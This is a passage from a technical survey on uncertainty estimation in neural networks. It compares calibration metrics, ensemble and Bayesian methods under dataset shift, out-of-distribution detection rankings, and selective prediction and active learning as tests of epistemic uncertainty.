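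Making a network wider does not by itself remove epistemic uncertainty. The infinitely wide Bayesian networks that D'Angelo and Henning studied still had posterior uncertainty. If an ensemble's disagreement disappears as its networks get wider, this is probably because the ensemble approximates the posterior less well, not because epistemic uncertainty has fallen.

Two works from 2026 report that ensemble disagreement vanishes, though neither tests network size. Young studies predictors trained across many datasets, such as models that learn a task from examples in their input. If training succeeds, every network learns the same correct averaged prediction. When the unknown is the result of a hidden fair coin flip, that prediction is 50%, so the networks' disagreement is zero even though one observation could remove the full bit of uncertainty. In his experiments, the ensemble's estimate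 of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds a similar collapse in graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the nodes of a graph. Ensemble members barely disagreed, even under covariate shift, where their errors grew. The paper attributes this to the smoothing in these architectures, which makes separately trained networks converge to very similar functions, and notes that networks of other kinds usually disagree much more. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with far more epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss than the ensemble, so the ensemble's estimate there was too low.

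## Calibration when the data shift

In the graph networks, ensemble disagreement stayed low under covariate shift while the errors grew. Researchers can notice such a mismatch only when the shifted inputs still have correct labels, as blurred photographs do and house numbers do not. The main alternative to OOD detection therefore uses images that keep their labels and tests whether a network's confidence, the probability it gives its top class, falls with its accuracy.

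### Three measures

A network is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and so on. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

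ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. If a network makes ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, they all fall in one bin and the ECE is 0.3.

The Brier score and log loss don't need bins. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the class occurs and 0 otherwise. Log loss, introduced earlier alongside regret, depends only on the probability given to the class that occurs. Unlike ECE, both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The table gives scores for three forecasters that each get six of ten two-class predictions right, using natural logs for the log loss.

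| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 on two (both right), 0.5 on eight (four right) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score by 0.18. The third forecaster is no better calibrated than the second, but it separates two certain answers from eight guesses, which improves the Brier score by another 0.08. ECE does not reflect this improvement. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. On CIFAR-10, that means giving each class a probability of 10%.

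### The 2019 comparison

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that neural networks had become poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, worked on most datasets. It divides all of a network's logits by a single number, the temperature, which the researcher chooses using held-out images. With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 74% instead of 94%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

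The researcher chooses the temperature on ordinary images and keeps it fixed, so it may be wrong once the images change. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities, giving 80 shifted versions of each test set. They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the shifted versions.

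| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with increasing shift for every method. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary images and under slight shift, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best under strong shift. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help in the same way, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from having more parameters. Five networks were enough for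 most of the gain.

When an ensemble's members disagree about a distorted image, averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. Temperature scaling uses only one network's logits, so it cannot detect such disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues accordingly attribute the ranking of methods under strong shift to whether each method takes epistemic uncertainty into account.

Their other datasets fit this explanation less well. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they simulated shift by replacing some categorical features with random ones. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for an ordinary network and 0.113 for temperature scaling. On handwritten digits, the best method under strong shift was variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over the weights to approximate the posterior. However, it had the lowest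 accuracy on ordinary digits, and they found it hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Newer networks and natural shifts

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best-calibrated families included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. These two families' calibration also worsened more slowly than that of the others as the distortion of ImageNet photographs increased. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated under strong distortion.

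Minderer and colleagues also found that the models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet also did so on other sets of images from its classes, including drawings and cartoons. This seems to contradict the 2019 result, but Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for improving uncertainty estimates, mostly on the same architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. Fitting a temperature to clean images adds nothing to what the network has learned about blurred ones. If a network is well calibrated without such a correction, the reason may be that its features also work on blurred images, though neither study tests this explanation.

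Minderer and colleagues also warn that the ranking of models by ECE can depend on the number of bins. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions in a bin, all with a confidence of 0.5, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will average about 0.12 by chance. At a confidence of 0.9, the gap will average about 0.07. Bins with few predictions therefore raise ECE more for less accurate models. In one set of networks, the relationship between accuracy and ECE changed direction with the number of bins.

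Synthetic distortions may not resemble the shifts that occur in deployment. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six datasets with real-world shifts from the WILDS collection. The next table compares an ordinary network with a deep ensemble on shifted data from five of them.

| Data and shift | Network type | ECE, ordinary network | ECE, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
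| Animal photographs from new camera locations | Convolutional | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| Satellite images from other years | Convolutional | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Cell images from new experimental batches | Convolutional | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | Transformer | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Online comments | Transformer | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Ensembles greatly improved the convolutional networks but hardly changed the transformers, which were small language models. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of each transformer ensemble ended up nearly identical because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since the convolutional ensembles in the table also started from shared pretrained weights. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be limited to the one transformer architecture they tested.

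They also report a signed ECE, which is negative for overconfident models and positive for underconfident ones. By this measure, ensembling mostly lowers confidence. This helps an ordinary network, which is usually overconfident under shift, but it can harm a method that is already well calibrated. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian method SWAG had an ECE of 0.018. Ensembling SWAG raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%, but also raised its ECE to 0.082 because it became underconfident. Ensembles' good calibration under shift may therefore come partly from correcting a common overconfidence, rather than from identifying which images the network has not learned.

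Good calibration also does not show that a method is close to the exact posterior. Seligmann and colleagues used the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 to measure how closely each method's predictions matched those of a nearly exact posterior. SWAG matched them better than the deep ensemble did, both on clean images and under distortion. But the deep ensemble was better calibrated on clean images, with an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.042 for SWAG and 0.069 for HMC itself. Other researchers have questioned how well the HMC samples represent the true posterior, so this comparison is uncertain.

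How much calibration worsens under shift also depends on the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ECE changed little on mildly distorted ImageNet images, with two methods becoming better calibrated, but that several methods became much worse calibrated on CIFAR-10. They suggest that ImageNet's wide range of photographs may explain the difference. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) extends the comparison to natural shifts across several kinds of imaging. It combines five training methods with ten corrections applied after training, and examines whether conclusions about networks trained from scratch also hold for classifiers fine-tuned from large foundation models.

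Researchers who benchmark epistemic uncertainty still use other tests more often than calibration under shift. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues named selective prediction, OOD detection and active learning as the three standard tasks for their benchmark. Their software can compute calibration error, but calibration under shift is not one of the three tasks.

### What the scores say about epistemic uncertainty

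Because shifted images have labels, researchers can measure log loss on them. The expected log loss is the regret plus an aleatoric part that is the same for every method. So if two methods make predictions for the same large set of blurred photographs, the difference between their average log losses is also the difference between their average regrets. A lower log loss is good evidence that a method has less epistemic error on those photographs, but it doesn't show that the method's epistemic score is high on the photographs where that error is large.

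None of the three measures depends on the epistemic score, because they use only the averaged prediction. They would treat the two animals in the earlier cat–dog table identically, although the models disagreed about only one. To distinguish them, a test would have to use more than the averaged prediction for a single input, for example by scoring joint predictions of several labels.

ECE can also stay nearly constant while a network learns more. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same residual network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More pretraining data consistently improved accuracy on ImageNet, but the network's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

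A forecaster that gives every CIFAR-10 class a 10% probability has an ECE of zero at every level of distortion, because blurring the test images doesn't change how common each class is. It would rank first on ECE despite having learned nothing about individual images. The Brier score and log loss would penalize its uninformative predictions, which is a good reason to report at least one of them alongside ECE.

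Good average results can hide a realistic model's failures on some inputs too. On the online comments dataset, the ordinary network correctly judged whether a comment was toxic 91.6% of the time, with an ECE of only 0.012. Seligmann and colleagues also tested it on comments that mention particular demographic groups. On the group where it did worst, it was right only 42% of the time and its ECE was 0.353, because its confidence was far too high. The deep ensemble's ECE on that group was almost the same, at 0.349.

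Calibration under shift can still be indirect evidence about epistemic uncertainty. If people can easily recognise the blurred animals, a network's errors on them come from what it hasn't learned, and a method whose confidence falls on those images is responding to that in some way. The evidence is weaker for heavy distortion, because people may be unable to tell what a badly pixelated picture shows, which makes some of the uncertainty aleatoric. It is also weaker as support for any particular way of representing epistemic uncertainty, since the vision transformers kept much of their calibration under shift as single networks, with no ensemble or posterior.

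### Whether the two tests agree

Ovadia and colleagues gave the same CIFAR-10 models both tests, using SVHN as the foreign dataset. The results partly agreed. Deep ensembles did well on both tests, and two Bayesian methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain did worse than an ordinary network on both. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on SVHN, but ensembles were better calibrated under strong distortion. High entropy on SVHN does not guarantee good separation, because a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of CIFAR-10 images. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling can change the ECE a great deal but cannot change the AUROC, because it keeps the confidences in the same order.

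A larger comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues found less agreement. They scored methods on ImageNet for OOD detection, calibration, and the ability to identify wrong predictions, among other tasks. Scores on most tasks were somewhat correlated across methods, but the AUROC for OOD detection was an exception. The OOD inputs were moderately distorted ImageNet photographs, and the distortion lowered accuracy by 27% from a baseline of 78.5%. The network therefore still classified more than half of the supposedly OOD images correctly, and a detector scored higher for being uncertain about them.

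Two hypothetical networks show how calibration and detection tests can conflict. Both are right on 90% of clean images and 90% of slightly blurred ones, and both have a confidence of 0.9 on every clean image. The first also has a confidence of 0.9 on every blurred image, so its ECE is zero and its AUROC for detecting blur is 0.5. The second has a confidence of 0.6 on every blurred image. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE on those images is 0.3, the same as for an overconfident network that has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time. The second network would score higher on the detection benchmark, although its lower confidence would only lead a user to distrust predictions that are usually right.

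Yang and colleagues' zoomed-in ostrich is a real example of a harmless change affecting detection scores. Outlier exposure also lowers accuracy on altered images. A detector that reacts to harmless changes may still be useful to someone who wants to know when data from a new camera arrive, but its reaction doesn't show that the network lacks knowledge about those images.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested methods on a mix of familiar and foreign inputs. They counted every prediction on a foreign input as an error and measured accuracy among the predictions above a given confidence. A method does well on this test by lowering its confidence on foreign inputs and on its own mistakes, but not by lowering its confidence on correct predictions. For DNA sequences, they trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on sequences from those ten and sixty others. Deep ensembles did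 best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

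## Why rankings of methods disagree

Choosing an uncertainty method based on a benchmark relies on the fourth premise, that the ranking of methods holds for other shifts and other uses. In practice, the ranking depends on the out-of-distribution dataset, the training set size, the network, the scoring formula, and whether researchers tuned the method on out-of-distribution images.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

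Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained the same type of network in the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, then tested it against several foreign datasets. They removed pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16. They compared four detectors, including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, without showing them any foreign images beforehand. The third, ODIN, also uses the top softmax probability, but first divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the image. The fourth, their own method POD, averages the squared distances in feature space from an image to stored images of each class, and keeps the smallest average.

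Each detector faced three rivals on 16 pairs, which makes 48 comparisons. The table gives the number that each one won.

| Detector | Full training set | 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 16 |
| POD | 29 | 26 |
| ODIN | 22 | 39 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 15 |

With the full training set, the Mahalanobis distance won most often, but it beat ODIN on only 12 of the 16 pairs. If a paper reported three of these pairs, chosen at random, ODIN would have about a 14% chance of being ahead on at least two. A researcher who chose the pairs after seeing the results could report only the four pairs that ODIN won.

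With the full training set, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN each beat the softmax baseline on 14 pairs, so Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion that none of these methods is inherently better than the others is a little too strong for that setting. But the order changed with 10% of the data, and ODIN then beat the Mahalanobis distance on 13 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance requires and POD does not. Their network has 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. A ranking from the full CIFAR-10 training set could therefore mislead a hospital with a few thousand scans.

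They also constructed two small problems in the plane to show why the choice of foreign dataset matters. In both, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier label every ID test point correctly. In the first problem, the foreign points lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. The linear classifier is most confident there, so its softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the foreign points lie close to the boundary, beside a few unusual training points, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 1 while the distance score has 0.325. The softmax score therefore works when foreign points lie near the boundary, and the distance score works when they lie far from the training data.

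### The probly rankings

The probly benchmark covers far more methods. Hofman and colleagues compared 23 of them with an ordinary network on ImageNet, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs (passes through the data). For CIFAR-10 they trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs. They used the epistemic score from the paper that introduced each method and averaged each result over three random seeds. The near dataset for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-100, and the far datasets were MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods.

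| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
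| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The two credal methods in the table build a set of plausible distributions from an ensemble, and they lead in every column. But other credal methods scored poorly. The decalibration method, which scored slightly below its ten-model rivals in the paper that introduced it, got only 0.600 on the far datasets for CIFAR-10. Hofman is the first author of both papers, so careless implementation by a competing research group can't explain the difference.

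The last two methods in the table, both evidential, did worse than the ordinary network in every column. A third evidential method, tested only on CIFAR-10, got 0.220 on the far datasets, so it usually rated foreign images as more certain than familiar ones. These results fit the theoretical doubts about evidential training. But on ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential deep learning and the posterior network considerably outperformed the other methods at telling the network's correct predictions from its errors. This advantage disappeared when the methods were compared at similar classification accuracy.

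Temperature scaling uses a single network, yet it slightly beat the deep ensemble on the near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. As with the softmax baseline, the AUROC doesn't show whether this result reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Across the 24 ImageNet entries, the rankings on near and far datasets agree well, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. The rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 agree less, with a rank correlation of about 0.59 for the near datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues had earlier compared rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for thirteen tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.5 or lower on nine of them. They advise against treating performance on CIFAR-10 as an estimate of performance on ImageNet.

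The ImageNet ranking of methods for far out-of-distribution detection also has a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the ranking for selective prediction. Part of this correlation comes from a few methods that did badly at everything. The Laplace approximation ranked fifth at far detection but fifteenth at selective prediction, behind the ordinary network. The deep ensemble ranked sixth at far detection and first at selective prediction.

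Averages over datasets hide some of the disagreement. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble have almost identical averages, but their results on individual datasets differ.

| Foreign dataset | Laplace approximation | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.700 | 0.717 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.870 | 0.849 |
| Textures (far) | 0.842 | 0.825 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.799 | 0.815 |

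Each method scores higher on one near dataset and one far dataset, so a paper that reported one of each could show either method ahead on both, depending on which datasets it used. The gaps are only about two points, and the Laplace result on NINCO varied by more than a point between seeds, so three seeds are not enough to settle this comparison.

### Networks and seeds

Of the 24 entries tested on both datasets, DDU changed rank the most, from fifth at near detection on CIFAR-10 to a tie for 21st on ImageNet. This may be because DDU needs many images per class to fit a Gaussian to each one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the ResNet-18 has 512 features, whereas ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class and the ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. When a class has fewer images than features, its estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions. The Mahalanobis distance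 had a milder version of this problem in the experiment with 10% of the training data.

The training recipe could also contribute. A network that learned its features without DDU's spectral normalization and then trained for 20 more epochs may not preserve distances as well as one trained with it from the start. The benchmark changed the dataset, the architecture and the recipe together, so their effects can't be separated.

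The random seed can also change the rankings. On the far datasets for CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.014 across the three seeds. This is larger than the gap between that network and seven of the other methods, so their order could easily change in a repeat of the experiment. The standard deviation on ImageNet was only about 0.003, but those runs started from the same pretrained weights. Training from scratch would probably produce more variation.

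Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the predictive model more systematically in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They used variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, with ten training runs for each setting. They found that the results of comparing two scores could change with the predictive model, even when the task and dataset stayed the same.

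### One set of predictions, many scores

An ensemble or a sampled posterior produces several probability distributions for each image, which a researcher has to reduce to one number. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of doing this for each method, and the best one for OOD detection often did not measure disagreement between the distributions. Their shallow ensemble, which has one shared network body and several output layers, was the best of the methods that produce a distribution over predictions. But it did no better than an ordinary network when they used the mutual information from the entropy formula as its score, so its lead came from a score that is not recommended in theory for epistemic uncertainty.

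The choice of score also explains the credal wrapper's lead over the deep ensemble in the probly benchmark. Hofman and colleagues reused the ensemble's ten trained networks for the credal wrapper without further training. The wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each class, forms the set of all distributions within those limits, and scores an image by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. On the near datasets for CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918. Because the networks were identical, the higher AUROC can't show that the wrapper's networks had learned more about which images were out-of-distribution.

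They also tested three epistemic scores on the same trained models: mutual information, the variance of the predictions, and a score based on the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The third score takes each ensemble member's highest class probability, subtracts the probability that member gives to the class the whole ensemble prefers, and averages the differences across members. If every member prefers the same class, the score is zero, however much their confidence differs. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. DARE is an ensemble whose members are trained to have weights as large as possible while still fitting the training data.

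| Method | Mutual information | Variance | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.877 |
| DARE | 0.929 | 0.856 | 0.618 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.898 | 0.869 | 0.633 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.714 |

DARE beats the Bayesian network by nine points with mutual information but loses to it by almost ten with the zero-one score. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should state the score it uses as explicitly as the method.

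Mutual information gave the highest AUROC for almost every method and dataset in this test. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) had already found that it was the best of the same three scores for OOD detection, but that other scores were better for other tasks. For active learning, the zero-one score consistently did best. For selective prediction, the paper argues that total uncertainty should use the same loss as the task, because the best rule rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss first, and a score that estimates this loss should rank the inputs correctly.

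Suppose a model gives two classes 50% each for one image, and for another gives one class 60% and four others 10% each. The entropies are 1 bit and 1.77 bits, so a user who cares about log loss should reject the second image first. A user who only cares whether the label is right should reject the first image first, because the chances of error are 50% and 40%. A benchmark that ranks scores on one of these losses will therefore tend to favour the score that matches it. The size of this effect in practice is less clear. Hofman and colleagues found that the three scores were nearly interchangeable for selective prediction on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with at least one clear exception, an ensemble whose members share most of their layers.

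Adding more scores to the comparison changes which one ranks first. Wang and colleagues computed six scores from the same predictions, three from the distribution and three from the credal set. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, averaged over their six predictive models, mutual information had the lowest AUROC, at 0.766. The generalized Hartley measure, a credal score, had the highest, at 0.830. A score that uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the predictions lie from the single distribution closest to them all came second, at 0.817.

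With two classes, the generalized Hartley measure is the width of the interval of plausible probabilities. If the models put the probability of "cat" anywhere between 40% and 60%, the measure is 0.2, and it is also 0.2 for 80% to 100%. Wimmer and colleagues found that mutual information lacks this property, since it is higher near certainty. The generalized Hartley measure becomes much harder to compute as the number of classes grows, because it sums over every subset of them, which means 1,024 subsets for CIFAR-10 and about 10³⁰¹ for ImageNet.

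The entropy gap that the credal wrapper uses did much worse in this comparison. It came last of the six on two tests with photographs of ships, but second on CIFAR-10 against FashionMNIST. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the gap can stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities widens. In a two-class problem, if the plausible probabilities of "cat" run from 50% to 100%, the highest entropy in the set is 1 bit and the lowest is 0, so the gap is 1 bit. The gap is still 1 bit if the probabilities run from 0% to 100%, although that range gives no information about the class.

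### Tuning on foreign images

Researchers tune some methods on out-of-distribution images. In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance was the only method tuned on the second of five levels of corruption. It was the best detector at that level, but its advantage was gone at the third. DDU, which also relies on the density of the training features, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The two methods differ in other ways, since the Mahalanobis method also perturbs each image before scoring it and DDU uses spectral normalization, but the tuning probably explains much of the gap between them.

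Methods with access to data from the task also did well on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which both fit their settings on held-out images, had much lower calibration error than the ordinary network but were no better at identifying wrong predictions.

Tajwar and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by repeating their experiment with ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance tuned on foreign images. With 10% of the training data, tuning increased the number of pairs on which the Mahalanobis distance beat POD from 6 of 16 to 10. ODIN had beaten POD and the softmax baseline on 13 pairs each, and after tuning it beat each of them on all 16. Tuning therefore made some comparisons more consistent, but it reversed the order of the Mahalanobis distance and POD. The untuned results are more relevant to users who don't know which foreign inputs to expect, because they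 cannot tune this way.

### Whether a sensitive test is a valid one

Wang and colleagues defend OOD detection because it distinguishes between scores more clearly than selective prediction does. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and SVHN as the OOD dataset, the AUROCs of their six scores ranged from 0.766 to 0.830. For selective prediction, they measured the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the model rejects more of them. It ranged only from 0.976 to 0.982. They explain that the predictions come from the same network whichever score is used, so rejecting somewhat different images barely changes the accuracy, which is high to begin with.

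The two ranges are not directly comparable, though. If the network is 93% accurate, rejecting images at random would give an area of 0.93, and rejecting every error first would give a perfect score of about 0.9975. The six scores then cover about 9% of the distance between random and perfect. AUROC runs from 0.5 for random to 1 for perfect, and the scores cover about 13% of that distance. Detection is still the more sensitive test, but by a factor of about 1.5, compared with the factor of eleven between the raw ranges.

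The scores also differed by small but consistent amounts on selective prediction. Wang and colleagues tested each pair of scores for a statistically significant difference with each of the six predictive models, so each score took part in 30 comparisons per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the entropy gap lost all 30 of its selective prediction comparisons, and the Wasserstein score won almost all of its 30.

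A test must be sensitive enough to help people choose between scores, but it can be sensitive to the wrong thing. Suppose two scores are identical except that one adds a small amount for every image with a smooth background. The altered score would get a much higher AUROC against SVHN, whose images show painted walls and metal plates. Selective prediction would barely distinguish the two scores, unless the network made unusually many or few mistakes on smooth backgrounds. The AUROC gap would reflect a real difference between the scores, but one that has nothing to do with what the network has learned.

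A detection result is more convincing when a different kind of test supports it. The Wasserstein score and the generalized Hartley measure took the top two places both at detecting SVHN and at selective prediction on CIFAR-10, so their lead probably doesn't come only from how the SVHN images look. The entropy gap beat mutual information at detecting FashionMNIST but came last on all four selective prediction tests, including the one on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested only against FashionMNIST would therefore have chosen the score that was worse at finding the networks' mistakes.

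## Decisions as a test

In selective prediction, the entropy gap was poor at finding a network's mistakes. Some researchers would judge every uncertainty estimate by the decisions it improves. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends letting practical use in concrete decisions, such as which data to collect, guide research on new methods. Such a test doesn't assume that out-of-distribution images should look uncertain. But the best score depends on the decision, and it is not always the true epistemic uncertainty.

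### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

In selective prediction, a system ranks inputs by an uncertainty score and answers only the least uncertain ones. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The usual metric is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier has a 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% chance of mislabelling four images. If the score ranks them in that order, the selective risk is 5% when the system answers only the first image, then 7.5%, 13.3% and 20% as it answers more. The area under the risk-coverage curve is roughly the average of these, 11.5%. If the score swaps the images at 10% and 25%, the area rises to 13.3%. A random order gives a selective risk of 20% on average at every coverage. Researchers often rescale the area so that the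 best possible order gets 0 and a random order gets 1. The score with the swap then gets 0.22.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* proves that the best score for this task is total uncertainty, the expected loss on each input. The image ranked most certain contributes to the risk at every coverage, while the image ranked last contributes only at full coverage. With four images, the weights from first to last are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the area is smallest when the images with the lowest expected loss are ranked first. The paper calls it "somewhat questionable" to evaluate purely epistemic scores with these curves, since even a perfect epistemic score is not the best one for the task.

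A system might instead abstain where its regret is high. Suppose a hospital sends difficult scans to a specialist. If a scan is so ambiguous that the specialist would also be guessing, referring it wastes the specialist's time. The hospital would rather refer scans on which the network does worse than the best possible predictor. The corresponding curve plots average regret against coverage, and the best score for deciding when to abstain is the true regret. Drawing this curve requires a dataset with many labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H.

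Paplhám and colleagues describe two images that would be rejected in opposite orders by selective prediction and by a system that limits regret. The first image is ambiguous, with true probabilities of 50% cat and 50% dog. The network predicts exactly those probabilities, so the aleatoric term is 1 bit and the regret is zero. The second image is certainly a cat, but the network gives "cat" only 55%, so the aleatoric term is zero and the regret is 0.86 bits. Selective prediction rejects the ambiguous image first because its expected loss is higher, while a system that limits regret rejects the clear cat first.

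Their theorem about weighted sums covers systems that have to limit both risk and regret. Such a system should answer an input when

(1 − λ) × A + λ × E ≤ τ,

where A is the true aleatoric term, E is the true regret, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. The two limits determine λ and the threshold τ.

The proof assigns a multiplier to each limit, a for risk and b for regret. An input's risk is A + E, so the penalty for answering it is a(A + E) + bE, which equals aA + (a + b)E. The system should answer when this penalty is below a fixed value. E counts toward both limits, so its weight is never smaller than A's. If the regret limit has no effect, b is zero, the weights are equal, and the rule ranks inputs by total uncertainty. If the risk limit has no effect, a is zero and the rule ranks them by regret alone. Selective prediction and the regret task are therefore the two extreme cases of this rule.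 With a = 1 and b = 2, the weights are 1 and 3, so λ is 0.75. The rule then rejects the clear cat before the ambiguous picture, as it does whenever λ is above about 0.54.

A method that estimated A and E well separately could serve every system in this family by changing the weights. Current methods gained only a little from doing so on Pig and Treeversity#6, the two datasets where risk and regret clearly differ. The largest gain was 22%, on Treeversity#6, for an ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. Even these gains are generous estimates, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images.

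On most other datasets, risk and regret order the images so similarly that one score suits every system in the family. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the true risk. Selective prediction ranked the methods there almost exactly as the regret task did (rank correlation 0.96), while near and far OOD detection correlated with the regret task at only 0.18 and 0.04. Selective prediction is a good substitute for a regret test only when most of a network's loss comes from what it has not learned. On Treeversity#6, its rank correlation with the regret task was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image. Training on all the annotators' votes reduced regret's share of the risk from 59% to 23%, and the correlation fell to 0.25.

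### Choosing which images to label

In active learning, the researcher trains a network on a small labelled set, scores a pool of unlabelled images, obtains labels for the highest-scoring ones, retrains the network and repeats. The usual metric is test accuracy averaged over the rounds, which is higher for networks that do well with few labels.

The best-known scoring rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), uses mutual information, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters once the label is known. BALD is therefore the best rule for choosing a single label when the goal is to learn about the parameters, but it can choose batches badly. If five nearly identical photographs of docked ships have the five highest scores, BALD picks all five for a batch of five, even though labeling one would provide most of the information.

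A user usually cares more about test error than about certainty over parameters. In that case, the best score for choosing a single label is expected error reduction, the expected fall in average test loss after retraining with that label. Computing it directly for 50,000 images and ten classes would take 500,000 training runs to choose one label, so researchers approximate it.

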